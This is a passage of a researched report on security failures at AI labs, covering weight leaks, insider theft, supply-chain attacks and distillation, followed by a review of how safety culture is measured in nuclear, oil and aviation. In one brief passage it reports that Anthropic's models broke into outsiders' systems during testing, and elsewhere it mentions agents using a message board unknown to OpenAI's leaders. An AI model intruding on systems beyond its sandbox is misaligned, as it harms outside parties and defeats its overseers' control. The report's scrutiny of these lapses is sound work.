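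Government help may not protect a lab from its own government. RAND mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign, but it warns that a lab will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Safety researchers often need to know how a lab trained a model as well as how the model behaves. To find an error like Anthropic's accidental training on its models' reasoning, someone has to read the inputs to the training code. If that code is in a restricted compartment, fewer people can check it.

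Compartments can also keep warnings from reaching the people who need them. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, though nobody had meant to hide it from them. A strict need-to-know rule would make such gaps more likely, so a lab that adopts one needs at least a few people who are allowed to see hazards across all compartments. Giving them that access conflicts with the strictest form of RAND's fifth security level for insights.

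The conflict is smaller for weights. RAND describes interfaces that would let trusted researchers run a model, and even train it further, without reading the weights, and a lab could give outside evaluators similar access. A lab can therefore protect its weights strictly and still allow thorough testing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. They take no position on which insights labs should keep secret, so a lab could also guard the techniques that make its models more capable and publish those that make them safer, though some techniques do both.

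Labs can give a limited number of people full access instead of choosing between secrecy and publication. Anthropic's policy is to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and to allow very few redactions in the version for outside reviewers. The company also plans to publish a proposal this month on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside labs. Each additional reader could leak information, but some scrutiny also improves security. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower channels and protections among their measures against insider threats.

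### Is the protection worth its cost?

Several companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by months. A sceptic could argue that theft gives an attacker only a few months' advantage, which hardly justifies securing a research company almost like a military base. RAND partly agrees, since it sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public.

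In tests on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that open-weight models performed worse than the best closed ones but were often still capable enough to cause concern. Some of the harm people fear from a stolen model may therefore be possible with open-weight models.

But a few months can matter a great deal when a model has a dangerous new ability. Restricting access to a model like Mythos gives software companies time to repair the flaws it finds, and they lose that time if someone steals the model on the first day. Open-weight developers may also decide not to release a model with the most dangerous abilities, in which case the gap for those abilities would last longer than a few months.

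The size of the gap between closed and open-weight models also affects how good the defences need to be. If open-weight models are six months behind, a thief who needs 93 days to copy a closed model gains about three months' advantage, and one who needs a year gains nothing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* similarly notes that slow theft may leave the thief with a model that is no longer valuable. A lab with a short lead can therefore get much of the benefit of preventing theft from measures that only delay it, such as traffic caps. These measures do not protect insights, because a thief can take one in minutes. Some insights lose their value within weeks as other people discover them, but some remain useful for years.

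Most of the dispute about cost concerns SL4 and SL5. Measures at SL1 and SL2 are cheap, and defence contractors already work under restrictions like those at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense of the strictest measures. Experts on both sides generally did not dispute that these measures were expensive or that the threat was real.

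Secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks take years to arrange, and Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027. To have the highest levels of protection in place by then, the company would have to start paying for them before it knew how dangerous those models would be or how far ahead of open models they would be.

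## Which security failures at AI labs are on record?

As of December 2026, no company, court or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Labs have lost other things, including source code, confidential designs, passwords and, for about two weeks, control over who was using a restricted model. Few of these losses required a skilled attacker. The table lists the main cases except the Hugging Face break-in.

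| Company and date | What got out | How | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Employee | Google | March 2024 |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of how models work | Outside intruder | Unknown | July 2024 |
| Meta, March 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Unidentified person posted them online | Internet users | March 2023 |
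| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Users' chats and secret keys | Database with no password | Wiz, a security firm | January 2025 |
| xAI, July 2025 | Access to at least 52 internal models | Key published by a government employee | Outside researchers | July 2025 |
| xAI, July 2025 | Confidential files (alleged) | Employee | xAI | August 2025 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Wrong setting | Fortune | 26 March 2026 |
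| Anthropic, March 2026 | 500,000 lines of source code | Packaging mistake | Outside developer | 31 March 2026 |
| Mercor, a supplier to several labs, spring 2026 | Up to 4 terabytes, by the hackers' account | Tampered software package | Unknown | By 2 April 2026 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of the restricted model Mythos | Contractor's access and a guess | Bloomberg | 21 April 2026 |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Some passwords and keys | Tampered software package | OpenAI | 13 May 2026 |

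### Weights that leaked from partners

At least two companies have lost control of model weights, but both had already given the files to outsiders. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan, The Verge reported. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the files, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. LLaMA was much weaker than current models, and Meta let anyone download its successor that July, so we can learn little from the leak about what a thief could do with a model like Mythos.

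In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. A lab that shares its model weights with partners relies on everyone who receives them to keep them secure.

### Secrets taken by intruders and employees

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker learned how the company's researchers design models, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). The public found out more than a year later from The New York Times, which reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives had told employees and the board in April 2023 but made no public announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not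 tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Companies often decide whether to disclose a breach based on whose personal data they lost. That test misses much of what matters at a frontier lab, because a rival can gain more from a training method than from a customer list.

The best-documented insider case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists among them designs for Google's AI chips, for the network cards that connect them, and for the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. By early 2023, Ding was setting up an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he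 could adapt Google's designs to build a similar supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, days before leaving Google.

A Google security manager testified that Ding evaded the company's internal security systems by cutting and pasting the data in a way that removed identifying information, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Ding kept his job for about 19 months after the first upload.

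In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one year less a day. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

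Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, while the Justice Department is trying to restore the espionage counts. After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors have so far proved only that an employee stole them while building his own business.

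The US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies over the case in October, including Ding's start-up and an incubator that had invested in it. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

xAI has made a similar accusation against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. It sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had uploaded confidential files to his personal storage three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. PPC Land quotes the complaint as saying that Li had access to parts of "the entirety of xAI's technology stack". Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds xAI's claim that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal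 lawyer present. These are one side's allegations, and the case illustrates how much a lab can lose if a single engineer can read nearly everything.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, this time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint. She reasoned that asking new employees to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI appealed in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes. The ruling concerned OpenAI's responsibility, so it does not settle whether Li took the files.

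### Leaks without an attacker

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Anyone who knew the address could read them without breaking in, although Delaney and Acharya call this a "backdoor". DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

That July, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked an access key for at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such a key lets its holder send questions to models on the company's computers but does not provide the weights. The company can also cancel the key, so this kind of leak is much easier to repair than stolen weights. The case is still worrying because one key opened so many models and someone outside xAI had it.

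Anthropic had two accidental leaks within a week in March 2026. First, anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve close to 3,000 of its unpublished files, including a draft announcement of its most capable model, Mythos. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the system behind the company's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic fixed the problem after Fortune reported it. The company blamed human error and said the files did not involve its core infrastructure or customer data. Making files private by default is safer because somebody will eventually forget to change the setting, and the mistake would then only delay publication.

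Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that developers copied the code widely within hours. The code was for the agent's harness, the software that tells a model how to use other tools and supplies some of its guardrails. Competitors could study how the harness worked and see which features Anthropic had not yet released. The leak exposed no model weights, customer data or passwords.

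An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Roy Paz, a security researcher, says in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) that large companies usually have several checks before code reaches the public and that Anthropic seemed to lack them. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If so, those safeguards failed to catch a kind of mistake the company had made a year earlier.

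### How one tampered package reached several labs

Programmers build most software from packages that other people write and update. An attacker who hides malicious code in a popular package can therefore reach thousands of companies without attacking any of them directly. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

In spring 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collects passwords and keys. LiteLLM is a package for connecting applications to AI models, and developers typically download it millions of times a day. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other customers. Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

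The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web (2026), citing court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated whether the breach had revealed anything about how they train their models.

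The breach seems to have helped a separate group get into Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had announced a preview of Mythos on 7 April and limited it to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding software flaws. That same day, a handful of people in a private Discord group gained access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor.

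Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group was still using Mythos, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and, according to The Next Web, had found no evidence that the problem extended further. A week later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that there were three unauthorised users and that Anthropic said it had revoked their access. The link to Mercor depends on Bloomberg's reporting, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it.

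The group could use Mythos but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out. "Leaked" is therefore a misleading word for this case. Still, Anthropic had restricted Mythos to keep it from people it had not approved, and the restriction failed on the first day.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a breach was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, by carelessness or on purpose. The chance that at least one does so is

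1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but a lab that wants many partners to test a dangerous model can't count on keeping out every unfamiliar user, so it needs a way to spot them quickly. Lindner also inferred that if a Discord group could break in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, since a contractor helped the group, and another intruder might not have such help.

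In May, TeamPCP also tampered with 84 versions of TanStack, a widely used set of packages for building web applications. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that the attack affected two OpenAI employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited number of passwords and keys from the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI replaced them, along with the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. A thief could use such a certificate to pass off malicious software as the company's own. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property.

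OpenAI disclosed this breach much faster than the 2023 intrusion. It had a practical reason, since users of its Mac applications had to install an update. Users don't need to do this when an intruder takes only research secrets.

Mistakes involving suppliers can also harm outsiders. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor, Anthropic's models broke into outsiders' systems three times. Anthropic found that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. It now asks outside testers to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.

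### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can distill a lab's model by sending it many questions, saving the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Developers commonly use the same technique to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief an exact copy at once, whereas distilling the model gives a rival only an imitation, mostly of the abilities its questions covered. The rival also needs chips and a capable model of its own to start from. The lab keeps some control over distillation, because it can close suspicious accounts and its safeguards still apply to the answers, but the rival's model need not have any safeguards.

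The measures that slow the theft of weights do little against distillation. Suppose a rival trains its own model on 10 million answers of 5 kilobytes each, collected over 100 days. That is 50 gigabytes, or half a gigabyte a day. If the lab sends its customers a terabyte of text a day, the rival receives 1/2,000 of it. A cap on outgoing data cannot stop this without cutting off ordinary customers, so the lab has to look for unusual patterns in the questions and accounts.

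On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to a Reuters report from November. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, so a company that does this breaks its agreement with them.

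Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily separate its effect from that of the companies' own research. Either way, distillation weakens the case that securing a lab's weights protects its lead.

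### Why silence is weak evidence

Outsiders appear to have been the first to notice at least five of the eleven failures in the table. This suggests that labs are poor at spotting their own leaks, but the record makes them look worse at it than they are. The public usually hears about leaks that journalists or security firms find, while labs can often quietly fix the ones their own staff find.

For the same reason, we can't use the table to rank the labs. Anthropic appears most often for 2026, but it publishes more about its failures than most labs do, and Fortune covered its leaks closely. A company with fewer entries may be more secure or may disclose less.

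None of the recorded cases required the resources of a state. They involved employees, criminal groups, forgotten settings and keys left in the open. These are the failures outsiders are most likely to discover, whereas a skilled spy would try to leave no trace. RAND's experts said that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public.

Theft of model weights would be especially easy to miss because the original files stay in place. A thief could run the copy privately, and the lab might learn of the theft only if someone reads its access logs.

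How much silence should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to hear of a theft. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that the public would have learned of such a theft 25 per cent of the time. After hearing nothing, the chance of a theft is

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16, or 16 per cent.

If the public would have learned of a theft 90 per cent of the time, the same lack of reports would lower the chance that one happened to about 2 per cent. The starting figure is invented, but the lower rate of discovery seems more realistic for a theft by a state.

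Some better evidence suggests that no large theft has taken place. The American agencies had good reason to expose Chinese theft, yet their public accusation was about distillation. A company that held the latest American weights would also have less need to distil the models. But an agency might keep a known theft secret to protect its sources, and a government that stole a model would not necessarily share it with commercial developers.

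Anthropic says it concluded in early April 2026 that "exposure was growing faster than our defenses", because Mythos was an attractive target and the company's internal use of agents had grown quickly. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which implies that at least some had not done so before.

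Most teams had met Anthropic's targets by early summer. The company reported no theft, but it had trained frontier models for years before making these changes. It has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether it would have noticed a careful thief in those years.

Reporting laws do not fill this gap. Under California's rule on stolen weights, a lab could have a model stolen and have no duty to tell anyone until somebody got hurt. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, but reports under it go to the AI Office, so regulators could know about a theft long before the public does.

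## How is safety culture measured, and do the measures predict accidents?

Companies and regulators in nuclear power, aviation and oil have tried to measure safety culture, hoping to find weak organisations before they have accidents instead of relying on records of past failures. Nobody can observe shared values directly, so assessors look for signs of them in what people say, do and leave undone.

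### What each method captures

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to reach a whole workforce. Employees rate their agreement with statements such as "people here report near misses", and the assessor compares the results across departments, sites or years. The answers describe the safety climate, and anonymity makes it easier for staff to criticise their managers. But a company can distort the results by choosing flattering questions, tying bonuses to the score or hinting at the answers it wants.

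Scores can also be too high without any interference. Managers at the agency that runs Norway's railway network gave much better scores on questions containing the word "safety" than on related questions without it (Rolfsen 2012, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). When the assessors asked why, a typical answer was that the word set off "organisational reflexes".

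Confidential interviews let an assessor ask for examples and follow up vague answers. The Norwegian agency's employees had rated its incident reporting highly in the questionnaire. They explained in interviews that they reported broken equipment but not their own or their colleagues' mistakes, because they feared punishment. Interviews can also mislead, because an employer may choose and brief the participants or have a lawyer sit in, and two interviewers may draw different conclusions from the same conversation.

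Assessors can also watch people work. They can see whether anyone in a planning meeting questions the schedule and whether the manager listens, or whether control room operators follow a checklist or fill it in afterwards. Observation reveals habits so familiar that staff wouldn't think to mention them. But people are more careful when somebody is watching, and a company may know which day the assessors are coming.

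Minutes, audit reports and maintenance logs show what an organisation knew and when. They are more reliable than memory, but the company may withhold some of them, and staff may write less down if they expect outsiders to read their messages. A well-written procedure also doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

Indicators such as overdue repairs, repeated audit findings and alarms out of service can show whether a company looks after safety when doing so is inconvenient. Managers can check them weekly, which is impossible with a survey. But they are easy to manipulate once someone's bonus depends on them, because staff can move a due date or close a repair order before finishing the work. Counts of near misses are especially hard to interpret, since a rise may mean only that people are reporting them more honestly, as it probably did among Denmark's air traffic controllers.

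### The nuclear traits and the maturity scale

Assessors also need to know what to look for. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident, lists ten traits of a healthy safety culture. The questions below are ones an assessor might ask about each trait.

| Trait | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Personal accountability | Who is responsible for this equipment, and do they know it? |
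| Questioning attitude | When did someone last stop a job because something looked odd? |
| Safety communication | Do managers explain the reasons for decisions that affect safety? |
| Leaders' values and actions | What do senior managers ask about when they visit the plant? |
| Decision-making | Do staff have to show that it is safe to continue, or that it is dangerous? |
| Respectful work environment | Do people listen to contractors and junior staff? |
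| Continuous learning | What has the plant changed because of an accident elsewhere? |
| Identifying and solving problems | How long do known faults wait for repair? |
| Environment for raising concerns | Can staff take a concern past their manager without fear? |
| Work processes | Do the written instructions match the way people do the job? |

Asking OpenAI staff the question about decision-making would have been revealing in June 2026, when they let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company has since put the burden of proof on those who want to continue after its most severe alarms.

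Assessors can use the list to decide what to examine, but it doesn't show how much each trait matters. A plant that does well on nine of the ten traits may still have a serious accident because it is weak on the other one.

Another approach places the whole organisation on a scale. The American sociologist Ron Westrum distinguished pathological, bureaucratic and generative organisations by how information flows through them. The psychologist Patrick Hudson added two stages and renamed the bureaucratic one, which produced a five-step scale of maturity:

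- **Pathological:** people hide problems, and managers care mainly about not getting caught.
- **Reactive:** the organisation takes safety seriously after an accident.
- **Calculative:** it relies on rules, systems and statistics.
- **Proactive:** it looks for problems before they cause harm.
- **Generative:** people at every level expect trouble, pass on bad news freely and treat safety as part of the job.

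The scale gives managers a simple way to discuss where their organisation is and what would be better. It also assumes that an organisation moves steadily from one stage to the next. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, cite earlier critics who pointed out that values and behaviour may vary instead. If they do, a rating may soon be out of date. A single rating can also hide large differences within a company, such as those among BP's refineries.

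### BP after the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) urged BP to commission an independent study of safety culture at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) carried out the study. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, whose theory treats accidents as failures of control.

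The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents. No lawyer or BP representative sat in on the interviews with hourly workers, but company lawyers attended those with senior refinery managers and corporate executives. BP withheld legally privileged papers, some emails, most records about individuals and a few files it considered sensitive, although it described some of this material orally. Engineers working for the panel spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Texas City, the panel instead relied on an audit that BP had commissioned under a settlement with the workplace safety regulator. The panel could send its own experts to observe that audit.

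In May 2006, the panel surveyed employees and contractors at all five sites about process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous materials. It found no suitable questionnaire on the subject, so it wrote its own, with 65 statements. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72 per cent) took part. The table shows the percentage of each group whose answer suggested a problem.

| What respondents indicated | Refinery | Operators | Maintenance technicians | Operations managers |
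|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety comes second to production in their work group | Texas City | 33 | 37 | 7 |
| Workers don't bother to report minor incidents and near misses | Texas City | 47 | 56 | 29 |
| Managers' actions do not show that process safety is a high priority | Toledo | 54 | 44 | 12 |
| They cannot challenge refinery managers on process safety without fear | Toledo | 52 | 50 | 24 |

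Fewer than 25 maintenance technicians answered at Toledo, so their figures are less reliable, but the operators' answers show much the same gap. Managers there knew that workers thought maintenance was poor and underfunded, but told the panel that the workers were wrong. Managers sometimes had a worse view of safety than workers did. At Texas City, 61 per cent of maintenance managers said that workers sometimes worked around safety concerns instead of reporting them, compared with about half of the operators and technicians.

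The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, including overdue equipment inspections and faults that auditors had found repeatedly. Each refinery had its own safety culture, which was particularly strong at Cherry Point in Washington State and weak at Toledo. The panel could not find out whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. It found that executives saw combined figures for several refineries, which made it harder to notice when one was in trouble.

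During their visits, the engineers found a hazard that a questionnaire would probably have missed. On a tower at the Whiting refinery in Indiana, thin metal discs beneath the relief valves were supposed to burst if the pressure rose too high. Pressure had built up between seven of the eight discs and their valves, which can prevent a disc from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the abnormal readings every quarter for two years. BP corrected the fault quickly after the engineers pointed it out.

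BP had also received many warnings about Texas City. A company review in 2002 observed that the site "often thrives on 'train wrecks'", and an audit the next year listed culture among the site's most important problems. Consultants delivered a study of the refinery's culture in January 2005, two months before the explosion. The 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery had already had two fatal accidents in 2004, so this was not difficult to forecast. But the assessments had correctly identified a dangerous plant, and the programmes BP adopted in response were largely ineffective.

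BP paid for the panel's work, but the head of the CSB judged it thorough, independent and credible in the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. A more important limitation was that nobody had used the questionnaire before, so the panel could not tell whether BP's refineries were worse than other companies'. The panel had to set its own threshold for a bad score, and recommended particular attention wherever more than 25 per cent of a group answered negatively.

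Other companies could have supplied the missing comparison by running the same survey. Two years after the panel reported, *The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) polled 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Most thought the findings applied to other plants, but they said few organisations had used the questionnaire, which was free to the public.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

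Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then ordered an expert review of how manufacturers of large passenger aircraft manage safety. In practice, the panel reviewed Boeing. Its members came from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, unions and other aerospace companies, and they published their findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

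Over 11 weeks, the panel held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour with employees of Boeing and the FAA, from production workers to a member of Boeing's board. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents. It also analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had carried out, but did not run its own. Panel members had to sign confidentiality agreements, which prevented them from publishing proprietary information or using assistants to search the documents. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them first.

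The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company. Executives described a "safety journey" with new committees, training and a reporting portal called Speak Up. Many employees did not know what the new programmes were for, and some doubted they would last. Employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous, so they preferred to report problems to their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports in the company's system. A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also end up investigating that employee's concerns.

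Boeing's documents gave a much better impression. The FAA had accepted the company's safety management system in 2020, and the panel agreed that its procedures matched international guidance. An assessor who read only the procedures would have missed that many employees did not understand their role in them.

A similar gap affected more than 1,000 Boeing employees who inspect and approve work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had given them new supervisors to protect their independence, but some engineers said they still reported to the old ones. The panel considered the change an improvement but thought Boeing could still punish these employees through their pay or by ranking them lower when it chose whom to furlough. The panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's measures were working, but the company provided none.

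Boeing counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. Workers at Texas City had told the Baker Panel that people gamed this kind of indicator by retaking a computer test after looking at the correct answers, and that supervisors sometimes took the test for them.

The Boeing panel published no percentages from its interviews or surveys, so readers can't tell how wide the gap was between managers and staff. Recent events may also have influenced its judgement. In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The panel acknowledged in its report that quality problems that became public during the review amplified its concerns. Boeing promised to learn from the findings, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’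 fear of retaliation*. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations, which include regular culture surveys and outside assessors.

### Do better scores mean fewer injuries?

The BP and Boeing panels began work after the fatal accidents, so they cannot show whether an assessment would have predicted them. Most studies that test prediction compare safety climate surveys with workplace injury records.

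In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues combined the results of many such studies and found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always moved in opposite directions, and 0 that they had no such tendency.) The correlation was only −0.14 for individual employees' perceptions of the climate.

A year later, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated the studies that measured safety climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. An organisation's safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, while past injuries predicted the climate score somewhat better, at −0.29. The climate score predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period.

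Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure accounts for in the other. For −0.24, this is 0.24² = 0.058, or about 6 per cent. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that a workplace with a below-average climate score will have an above-average injury rate is

0.5 + arcsin(0.24) / π ≈ 0.58, or 58 per cent.

The chance for a workplace with an above-average score is 42 per cent. An insurer that covers thousands of workplaces could use this difference, but it is too small for a regulator to use in judging whether a particular factory is dangerous.

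Beus's second figure points to reverse causation, in which an injury lowers the climate score. People who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to think less of their employer's commitment to safety. An accident can also improve the culture. After the Texas City explosion, BP restarted the refinery slowly, and only after inspecting every piece of equipment in each unit. Managers told the Baker Panel that workers had begun to believe the company was serious about safety. A survey taken after an accident may therefore measure a different culture from the one that existed before the accident.

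Underreporting can hide a real connection between safety climate and injuries. Workers who fear their managers may give the climate a low score and also keep quiet about injuries, so a workplace with a poor climate appears to have a good safety record.

Survey scores are more closely related to how people behave than to accidents. *Safety climate and mindful safety practices* describes a well-established finding that employees work more safely when they believe their organisation values safety. This gives managers a good reason to improve the safety climate. But a plant can have careful workers and still explode because of a faulty design or a decision made at headquarters.

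### Why injury rates are a poor guide to disasters

Falls and vehicle accidents at a refinery usually hurt one person at a time, and companies can prevent many of them with handrails, protective clothing and driving rules. These precautions don't fix a corroded pipe or a broken alarm. BP had reduced its injury rates considerably before the Texas City explosion, and the Baker Panel found that this created false confidence. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the agency told BP's executives to adopt new indicators of safety.

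The Baker Panel had examined only BP's refineries, but the same contrast appeared in the company's offshore drilling. In April 2010, executives visited the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people.

Research on injuries is even less informative about AI labs, where most people work at desks. A lab could have no injuries and still be careless with a dangerous model.

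In a 2014 study, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes surveyed staff at nearly every American nuclear plant and compared the answers with operating problems, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, and with the regulator's findings. Plants with better safety culture scores tended to do better on several of these measures. This is some of the best evidence that culture surveys capture something important in a high-hazard industry. But a correlation can't show whether the culture caused the better performance, and an unplanned shutdown is far less serious than a meltdown.

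Researchers can't easily test predictions of disasters themselves because there are too few of them. Suppose a poor safety culture makes a disaster five times as likely, raising the risk at each plant from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 2,000. A study follows 50 plants with a good culture and 50 with a poor one for ten years. The expected number of disasters is

500 / 10,000 + 500 / 2,000 = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3.

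The chance that none of the plants has a disaster is about 74 per cent (e^−0.3). The researchers would then have no disasters to compare with the culture scores, even though a poor culture was extremely dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they show why failing to find a link between culture scores and disasters would not prove that culture is unimportant.

### Good scores before two accidents

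A serious accident can follow a favourable safety culture score. In 2003, a survey of safety culture on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform operated by Statoil, gave favourable results. In November 2004, the company lost control of a well it was preparing for reuse, and gas rose from the seabed around the platform. Most of the crew evacuated, and the 35 people who stayed on board brought the blowout under control.

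*Assessing safety culture*, by Antonsen, compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, he found that the survey had indicated the opposite of what the investigators would later find.

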